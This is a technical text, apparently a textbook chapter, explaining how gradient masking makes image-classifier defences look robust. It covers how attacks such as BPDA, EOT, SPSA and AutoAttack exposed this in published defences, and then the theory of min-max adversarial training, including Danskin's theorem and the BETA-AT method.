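Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before an ordinary network sees the image. Rounding turns a smooth slope into a staircase that is flat except at the jumps, so backpropagation returns a gradient of zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, since a pixel at 0.54 needs to rise by only a little over 0.01 to round to 0.6 instead of 0.5.

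*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a way round such steps, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack uses the real rounding to compute the network's answer, but replaces it with a similar smooth function to compute the gradient. In this case, the smooth function leaves the image unchanged. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Using the smooth function to compute the answer as well worked far worse, and didn't work at all against one defence.

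Randomness can also make a defence seem to resist PGD. If a defence resizes each image by a random amount, the gradient from one run describes only that run. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from several runs, which estimates the gradient of the average loss. Suppose the average gradient for some pixel is 1 and each run adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single run then gives the right sign 63% of the time, compared with 93% for an average over 20 runs.

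Saturated scores cause the same failure in a network with no rounding or randomness. Once the true class leads by more than about 104 points, the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero in single precision and PGD can't move, as described in the section on projected gradient ascent. Restarting from a random point helps only if the lead there is below that threshold.

The gradient becomes inaccurate well before that. Software usually computes the true class's part of it as $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y$, and $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the lead passes about 17 points. This term is then zero, so the true class's score no longer contributes to the step.

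Dividing every score by 10 fixes this. The classes stay in the same order, so the network gives the same answers, but a lead of 120 points falls to 12, the rival's probability rises from about $10^{-52}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$, and the gradient is no longer zero. Croce and Hein (2020) tried this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. PGD had been ineffective against it, but rescaling the scores alone gave a much more accurate measurement of its robustness.

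Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, applied the trick in reverse to text classifiers. They scaled up the scores of a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, which made it overconfident. Its accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20% to 59%. Both versions give the same answer to every input, so they have exactly the same adversarial examples, and the 39-point gain came only from the attack failing to find more of them. Raina and colleagues also found that normalising gradients during training can produce the same overconfidence by accident.

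### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within each paper's own threat model. Since the nine were all the defences of this kind at the conference, seven out of nine is a fair estimate of how common the problem was at the time.

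One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. BPDA, which replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, lowered this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained on a weaker attack and so hadn't learned to resist theirs.

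Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had considered an attack over a larger set of random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. EOT lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an image counted as misclassified only if the network got it wrong in all ten runs.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Some of the generator's outputs are themselves adversarial examples, and a perfect search for the closest image would return them unchanged. In practice the search is imprecise and sometimes undoes the attack, so the attack succeeded on only 45% of digits.

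The remaining two defences trained on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed figure. One was the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with a claimed accuracy of 47%.

### Search without gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time with a different tool. Their attack, SPSA, never differentiates the network. It picks a random vector $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, computes the loss $J$ a short distance $c$ along it in both directions, and estimates the gradient as

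$$\frac{J(x + c\,v) - J(x - c\,v)}{2c}\; v$$

It then averages this over many random vectors. Because $c$ is not infinitesimal, the two points can lie on different steps of a staircase, so the estimated slope can be nonzero where backpropagation gives zero.

| Defence | Data and ε | Accuracy in the earlier kind of test | Re-test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
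| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | averaged gradients | 1% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD on the whole model | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

PixelDefend moves each image towards more probable images before classifying it. This takes a long chain of computation, which makes gradients vanish. BPDA had reduced its accuracy to 9%, and SPSA later reduced it to 10%, so two teams using unrelated methods got similar results.

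The denoising network failed for another reason. It cleans the image with an ordinary differentiable network, so its gradients were available. Its developers had tested it with adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier, and those examples no longer fooled the classifier after cleaning. Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and ran PGD on it.

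They found the same weakness in a detector that flags improbable images. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples and wrongly flagged 1% of clean images. After they added a term to the attack's objective that rewarded probable images, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

The adversarially trained network resisted SPSA, which succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on another adversarially trained network, which had 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under untargeted PGD. These results are good evidence against severe masking, but SPSA is far less efficient than a gradient attack, so the higher accuracy under SPSA doesn't show that PGD found every adversarial example. Uesato and colleagues call their result "far from conclusive".

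### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspicious. None of them should occur if the gradient attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack is probably stuck.
- Black-box attacks, including examples transferred from another network, beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker could use the same examples, so the white-box search must have missed them.
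- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the image entirely.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Accuracy stays high as $\varepsilon$ grows. Larger balls contain the smaller ones and should yield many more errors.

One of these signs appeared in the original thermometer encoding results. Examples transferred from another adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

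Masking can also arise unintentionally. Mądry and colleagues report this in their own MNIST network, trained on ℓ∞ attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Under an ℓ2 limit, PGD found hardly any adversarial examples even at $\varepsilon = 4.5$, although perturbations of that size can change which digit a person sees. An attack that uses the network's decisions instead of its gradients showed that the network was much less robust than the PGD results had suggested.

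They tentatively suggest that the first layer had learned to threshold the pixels. For example, if a filter outputs zero for any value below 0.5, a black pixel can rise by 0.3 with no effect, which is real protection against the ℓ∞ attack. But an ℓ2 budget of 4.5 allows an attacker to turn 20 pixels from black to white, since $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$. The filter doesn't stop that, yet its gradient at a black pixel is zero. The gradient therefore doesn't show that those pixels matter, and PGD can overestimate the model's ℓ2 robustness.

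The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Athalye and colleagues said that their five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which studies defences that inject random noise into the network. Masking can occur without any of the five signs, so passing the checklist doesn't prove that a defence is sound.

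### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who has read how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defence papers that included such an attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with an adaptive attack in their original papers. Their attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, and most ended up no more robust than a baseline model.

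Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they chose, but that doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, because they picked papers to illustrate different ideas and kept only one where two seemed likely to fail in the same way. They did report every defence they chose, so they didn't drop any that resisted. They also sent their results to the developers before publication, and in all but one case the developers agreed that the attacks worked.

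The successful attacks needed no new techniques. They were simpler than those in the original papers and stayed as close as possible to gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In five of the thirteen evaluations, an important problem was that the loss poorly represented the attacker's real goal. Even the image that maximised such a loss could be classified correctly, so the attacker has to change the loss because better optimisation won't help.

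One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, the outputs $(3.00, 2.99)$ become $(3.00, 0)$, but $(3.00, 3.01)$ become $(0, 3.01)$. Small changes in the image therefore make the network's predictions jump, and the gradient at one point does not indicate the loss nearby.

Tramèr and colleagues also found several defences that made adversarial training worse, as thermometer encoding had. If the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist the ones a better attack will find.

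### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for every new defence takes skill and time, and Croce and Hein had seen even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines evaluate their defences badly. They therefore built AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- APGD, their adaptive form of PGD, for 100 steps on cross-entropy.
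- APGD on a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that makes 5,000 queries and uses the network's scores but no gradients.

APGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and checks whether to halve it at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss hasn't improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size wasn't halved there. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. The early steps search the whole ball, and the later ones refine the best result. Shrinking the step also stops the search from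 alternating forever between two points on either side of a maximum, as plain PGD can.

The new loss addresses saturated scores. If $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ are the three highest scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the true class's score minus the highest other score, and the minus sign in front of the fraction makes the loss positive only if the network errs. Scaling all the scores scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss does not change. With scores of 120, 0 and −40 and the first class correct, DLR is $-120/160 = -0.75$, and it stays at −0.75 if every score is divided by 10. Cross-entropy has no usable gradient at the original, larger scores.

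When the attack targets class $t$, $z_t$ replaces the highest score among the incorrect classes in the numerator, and the denominator becomes $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$. Without the second change, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever $t$ was the third-ranked class and the network was still correct. The loss would then be −1 at every nearby point, so its gradient would be zero and could not guide the attack.

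Changing the loss reduced accuracy more than adapting the step size did. Across 43 deterministic models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. APGD, which adapts the step size, left 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. The margin loss was nearly as effective as DLR on average, but on one model it left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did.

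### Why several targeted runs can beat one untargeted run

Any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so it may seem wasteful to choose a wrong class in advance. The benefit comes from where the search goes. Take a single pixel with $\varepsilon = 1$ and two wrong classes, A and B, whose scores relative to the true class are

$$z_A - z_y = -1 + 0.9\,\delta, \qquad z_B - z_y = -2 - 2.2\,\delta$$

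At $\delta = 0$, A is the closer rival, and its score rises as $\delta$ increases. An untargeted attack on the margin therefore moves right to $\delta = 1$, where A still trails the correct class by 0.1. The cross-entropy gradient depends on both rivals, but A's larger probability outweighs B's steeper slope, so an attack on cross-entropy also moves right. An attack targeting B moves left to $\delta = -1$, where B leads by 0.2 and the network misclassifies the input.

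With the margin loss, a random restart would solve this one-pixel problem about a third of the time. Random restarts are less reliable on real images, because random noise barely changes the scores and the highest-scoring wrong class tends to be the same at every starting point. Targeting each wrong class in turn sends the searches in different directions. Tramèr and colleagues recommend such "multi-targeted" attacks when an untargeted objective is awkward to formulate.

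Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts of APGD on the DLR loss with nine targeted runs. The targeted runs left lower accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, by up to 12.5 points, though the comparison somewhat favours them because there are more of them. On MNIST, the untargeted runs did better on six of nine models, but by less than 1.5 points each time. On datasets with more than ten classes, AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which keeps the computation the same for 1,000 classes as for ten.

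### How far AutoAttack lowered published figures

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, using the same settings throughout. Accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, accuracy was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. In nine tests on six randomised models, accuracy under AutoAttack was always lower than published, by more than 10 points in seven of the tests.

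Some of the reductions were large, but the median across the 46 models in the paper's main table was about 4 points. The most robust models used variants of adversarial training, and their published figures were mostly a few points too high.

The results of the separate attacks show why a single one isn't enough. This table gives the accuracy left on four of the models, in percent:

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
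|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 defence with saturated scores | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the saturated model, attacks using the cross-entropy loss found almost no adversarial examples, while attacks using the scale-free loss nearly halved the accuracy. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples. Random search beat every gradient attack there, which is the second warning sign on the list and suggests that even the 18.5% figure is too high.

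A weaker form of the same sign appears in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, this time under the ℓ∞ limit it was trained for. Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 88.6%, while the gradient attacks left it at 90.6% or higher. Most of that difference probably comes from the number of runs, because PGD with 20 restarts of 100 steps had already lowered accuracy to 89.3%.

These large reductions don't contradict Doldo and colleagues, who found that plain PGD usually comes within one point of the ensemble on ImageNet. Their models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attacks, and PGD works well on adversarially trained networks. It fails when gradients are masked, which nobody can rule out before testing. Even with adversarial training, the gap can exceed one point. For one adversarially trained ImageNet network, Croce and Hein found robust accuracy of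 31.0% with 100 steps of APGD on cross-entropy and 27.6% with all four attacks. PGD is a sensible first attack because any image it breaks needs no further testing, but a published robustness figure should also include other attacks.

### Standard tests and attacks designed by hand

AutoAttack has become the usual way to measure robustness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench by then covered more than 120 models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack had achieved. The second figure matters because a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that a specialised attack finds. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still used AutoAttack to score their networks and described the result as an upper bound.

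Researchers disagree about how much of this work a program can do. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken every defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* describes a method that automates part of the task by searching for a combination of the attacks in AutoAttack instead of fixing it by hand. Such a search only chooses among existing attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences by reading the code, noticing that the defence depended entirely on one component, and writing a loss that targeted it, which the search doesn't do. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, so a defence evaluated only with AutoAttack has been tested less than they intended.

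If a paper claims 80% accuracy under attack and a re-test within the same limits leaves 30%, the claim was wrong. A re-test that fails to break a defence is weaker evidence because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, one working attack is enough to break a defence, while defending it means showing that no attack can work. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept its 47% accuracy when tested by BPDA's inventors and with SPSA, but AutoAttack then reduced it by three points, so its robust accuracy is at most 44.0%.

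One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's collection was trained so that a verifier could prove its robustness image by image. The proofs cover 93.32% of the test digits at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The model still classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack, so its robustness is undecided on only 0.64% of the digits.

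## From the attack to min-max adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the $n$ training images:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Each term is the loss at a single point. Nothing in the sum limits the loss elsewhere in the ball around $x_i$, and PGD shows how high that loss can be. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of test photographs correctly, but only 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The natural response is to include the attack in the training objective, by replacing each image's loss with the highest loss in its ball:

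$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels, and $\rho$ is the robust loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image after seeing the weights.

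Training on randomly perturbed images has a much weaker objective, because it minimises the average loss over the ball. If the loss is 5 in 0.1% of the ball and zero everywhere else, the average is 0.005 even though the maximum is 5.

The inner problem is untargeted because $L$ is the loss on the true label, which increases when probability shifts from the true label to any wrong class. Robustness requires an untargeted inner problem because any misclassification is a failure.

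### Earlier versions of the formula

Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max approach back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published a theory of decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Researchers in robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics, have studied such problems for decades. In 2015, Huang and colleagues applied a version of the formula to neural networks in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, as did Shaham and colleagues in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. The common practice of training on FGSM examples also fits the formula, since FGSM solves the inner problem exactly if the loss is linear over the ball.

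Mądry and colleagues say their main addition was a better inner search, with evidence that it works. The 2015 papers used one-step attacks and treated the inner maximisation as potentially hard. Mądry and colleagues used many steps and found that PGD reaches similar losses from different starting points. They also criticise Shaham and colleagues for testing only against FGSM, which gave 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, a budget so large that no model can do better than guessing against the strongest attack.

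### The training loop and its cost

Adversarial training runs the attack inside the usual training loop:

```
Input: training data, budget ε, attack steps k, learning rate η

repeat:
    draw a batch of images and labels
    for each (x, y) in the batch:
        δ ← result of k PGD steps on L(θ, x + δ, y), with θ fixed
    g ← average over the batch of the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y)
        with respect to θ
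    θ ← θ − η · g
```

The attack runs for all $k$ steps even if the model misclassifies the image earlier. The weight update then treats $\delta$ as a constant, so backpropagation doesn't pass through the attack steps. Mądry and colleagues use one random start per image. They see no benefit in restarts during training, because the attack starts from a new random point each time the image comes up.

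Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per update. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so $k$ steps multiply the computation by about $k + 1$. The factor is about 8 for Mądry and colleagues' seven-step training on CIFAR-10 and about 41 for their 40-step training on MNIST. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) says adversarial training is so much slower than ordinary training because of these repeated gradient calculations.

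### What a small robust loss guarantees

If the robust loss is small, no allowed attack can cause many errors, whatever method it uses. For cross-entropy, this guarantee can be put into numbers. A loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ always means a correct answer, so every image with an adversarial example in its ball has a maximum loss of at least $\log 2$. This gives

$$\text{share of images with an adversarial example} \;\le\; \frac{\rho(\theta)}{\log 2}$$

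A robust loss of 0.07 limits that share to about 10%. Once $\rho$ reaches 0.69, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative. A network that ignores the image and gives ten classes equal probability has a robust loss of 2.30 at every $\varepsilon$, so training can lower the robust loss from 2.30 to 0.69 before the bound becomes useful.

PGD can't deliver this guarantee. It returns the loss at one allowed perturbation, which is at most the maximum, so the average loss under PGD is only a lower bound on $\rho$. A training loss of 0.07 under PGD is compatible with a true robust loss of 0.07 or of 2. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training, and took this as a sign that they were solving the original problem. The fall does show that the weight updates work against the training attack, but the loss would also fall if training only made adversarial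 examples harder for PGD to find. On the small PGD-trained network that Tjeng and colleagues checked exactly, PGD found no adversarial example for 12% of the vulnerable images.

Training on a provable upper bound avoids this problem, because if the upper bound is small, the true maximum must be too. Tjeng and colleagues' convolutional MNIST networks were trained this way. The guarantee still covers only the images on which someone has computed the bound, and a low robust loss on the training set doesn't ensure a low one on new images.

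### Danskin's theorem

Lowering $\rho$ by gradient steps requires its gradient with respect to the weights. Computing this gradient seems difficult because the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, shows when the gradient can be computed as if that perturbation were fixed.

For a single image, let $g(\theta, \delta) = L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$ and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} g(\theta, \delta)$, and let $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ be the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. Suppose that $\mathcal{S}$ is closed and bounded, as an $\varepsilon$-ball is, and that $g$ and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ are continuous. When the weights start to move in a direction $h$, the rate of change of $\phi$ is then

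$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

If only one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to $\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$. The training loop can then compute the correct gradient while holding $\delta^*$ fixed.

Logistic regression is a concrete example of this. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and no bias, the worst perturbation is $\delta^* = -\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which reduces the margin from $y\,w \cdot x$ to $y\,w \cdot x - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If no weight is zero, the derivative of this reduced margin with respect to $w$ is $yx - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Differentiating $y\,w \cdot (x + \delta^*)$ with $\delta^*$ held fixed gives $yx + y\delta^*$, which is the same vector because $y^2 = 1$. If some $w_i$ is zero, changing pixel $i$ doesn't affect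 the margin, so every allowed $\delta_i$ is equally bad and the reduced margin has no gradient at that $w$.

In practice, adversarial training doesn't meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem. ReLU networks have points where the gradient jumps, although Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. More seriously, PGD may not find a maximiser. Maini and colleagues accept that the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, but note that adversarial training still seems to give good robustness against the kind of perturbation used in training.

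Liang and colleagues use a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires at least one optimal perturbation. They show that a suboptimal perturbation can give a gradient of zero, which stops training. Cross-entropy can come close to this because the gradient for each class's weights contains the factor $p_j - e_j$, which is nearly zero when the network is almost certain of the right answer. If the attack finds only perturbations that leave the network this certain, the weights barely move, even though a perturbation it missed may cause an error.

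Mądry and colleagues respond by considering only the part of the ball in which PGD's result is the true maximum. The theorem then shows that training makes progress against an attacker confined to that part, though the loss may rise elsewhere in the ball.

### A corollary that fails

Mądry and colleagues also claimed, as a corollary, that when several perturbations tie for worst, a small step against a nonzero gradient at any one of them will lower $\phi$. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false.

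A co-author of the refutation, Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives a counterexample with a single weight:

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in [-1, 1]} \theta\delta = |\theta|$$

At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ ties for the maximum. The gradient at $\delta = 1$ is 1, so by the corollary, moving $\theta$ to the left should lower $|\theta|$, but it raises $|\theta|$. This is a counterexample to the corollary, though a mild one, because $|\theta|$ is already at its minimum and no step could have lowered it.

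The failure is more troubling when the loss could have fallen. Suppose that a network has two weights and that two perturbations, A and B, tie for the highest loss. The gradients with respect to the weights are $a = (1, 0)$ at A and $b = (-2, 1)$ at B. For small steps, the change in each loss is the product of the step and its gradient:

| Change in the weights | Loss at A | Loss at B | Higher of the two |
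|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.1a = (-0.1,\; 0)$ | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| $-0.1b = (0.2,\; -0.1)$ | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| $-0.1(a + b)/2 = (0.05,\; -0.05)$ | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| $(-0.1,\; -0.3)$ | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training on either A or B alone makes the other worse. Even averaging the two gradients raises the maximum loss. The last step lowers both losses, so a descent direction exists, but neither gradient gives it. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks all the changes in proportion.

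The original proof shows that $\phi$ rises when the weights move along the gradient. Its mistake is the inference that $\phi$ must therefore fall when they move the opposite way. That inference is valid for a smooth function but not at a kink. In the example, the maximum changes at a rate of 1 along $a$ and 2 along $-a$, so it rises in both directions.

Exact ties are rare in the sense that, for almost every setting of the weights, $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, and any true maximiser gives it correctly. But minimising a maximum tends to drive the weights towards ties, because lowering the highest loss stops reducing the maximum once another loss is equally high. Near-ties also seem to be common. Cevher, in seminar slides titled *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, shows that attacks on one image from different starting points reach perturbations that are far apart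 but have similar losses, much as Mądry and colleagues had found.

A near-tie limits how large a step can be before it raises the maximum loss. If the loss at B is 0.01 below the loss at A, increasing $\eta$ in the step $-\eta a$ lowers the maximum only until $\eta = 0.0033$, where the two losses meet. Beyond $\eta = 0.005$, the maximum is higher than before the step.

### Combining several worst cases

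Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). As Raina and colleagues describe it, DDi collects a limited number of adversarial examples, computes the weight gradient at each, and looks for the best weighted average of those gradients. In the example, that average is $0.7a + 0.3b = (0.1, 0.3)$, the shortest weighted average of $a$ and $b$. Its negative, the last step in the table, is the direction of steepest descent.

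On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. The networks in this comparison used smooth activations instead of ReLUs and had no batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales a layer's signals using their mean and spread across the batch. On the much more common networks with both ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training did better. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this, and Cevher tells his students that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. DDi also takes more computation, because an update with $M$ adversarial examples per image and $k$ attack steps for each needs about $M(k + 1)$ forward and backward passes.

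One possible reason PGD training works anyway is that errors in single updates can cancel out over several. This can happen in the exact tie between A and B. If each update uses only the gradient at the perturbation that currently has the higher loss, starting with A, and both losses stay linear, the first update raises the maximum by $2\eta$, and the maximum doesn't drop below its starting value until the tenth. Over those ten updates, training uses A's gradient seven times and B's three times, which is the same 70:30 mixture that DDi would have computed, and both losses fall by $\eta$ overall.

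This depends on the attack finding the worse perturbation every time. It would explain how PGD training makes progress without descending at every step, but not why it beats DDi on common networks.

### Should the attacker and the defender use the same loss?

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, which applies even when the attack is perfect and there are no ties. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Adversarial training has this form if the attacker tries to cause errors and the defender tries to prevent them. In practice, both use cross-entropy as a surrogate for the error.

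This substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can remove the error by pushing cross-entropy low enough. But the attacker can raise this bound without raising the error. Even an attacker that maximizes cross-entropy perfectly can pass over an adversarial example in favour of a correctly classified point with a higher loss, as in the three-class example earlier. Robey and colleagues conclude that using a surrogate loss for both players removes all guarantees about the trained model's robustness.

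They propose giving each player its own objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \max_{j \ne y}\, \big(z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big)$$

The attacker now maximises the margin, so a perfect attacker would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the point the attacker returns. The game is no longer zero-sum because the two players optimise different quantities.

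Their algorithm, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), runs one gradient attack for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Training on these perturbations is called BETA-AT. Robey and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, using ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers. They tested two versions of each network: the best one during training, chosen on separate validation images, and the final one. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of their five attacks left, in percent:

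| Training method | Best version, no attack | Best version, attacked | Final version, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

The PGD-trained network lost about four points between its best and final versions, an example of robust overfitting, while the BETA-trained networks lost less than half a point. But most of this advantage disappears if training stops at the best version. With 10 attack steps, BETA-AT is then ahead by 0.7 points. That lead is close to the sampling error of each figure, which is about half a point assuming the usual 10,000 test images. BETA-AT also needs about 91 forward and backward passes per update, compared with 11 for PGD training, because it attacks nine wrong classes.

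Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the mismatch between cross-entropy and error, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause because BETA-AT changes both the attacker's loss and the number of attacks on each image. As a test of robustness, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. But targeted APGD with the same number of steps did equally well or slightly better on all nine, so attacking every wrong class may matter more than the new objective.

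Training with a surrogate loss can still give a guarantee. The bound $\rho / \log 2$ uses cross-entropy for both players and is valid whenever $\rho$ is the true robust loss. The objection to surrogates does apply when the losses are large, as on CIFAR-10, where more than half the images have adversarial examples. There, training can lower the highest cross-entropy without correcting any errors.

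There are other reasons to keep the zero-sum form. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin have the same maximisers, so the mismatch doesn't arise. With 1,000 classes, BETA would need 999 attacks per image unless it left some classes out. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, PGD on cross-entropy was a slightly stronger attack than PGD on the margin.

The zero-sum form also preserves the connection to Danskin's theorem. When the attacker and the model use the same loss and a single perturbation maximises it, the weight update can ignore how that perturbation moves as the weights change, because the movement has no first-order effect on the loss. In BETA-AT, the perturbation maximises the margin, so its movement can change the cross-entropy to first order, and the weight update omits this effect.

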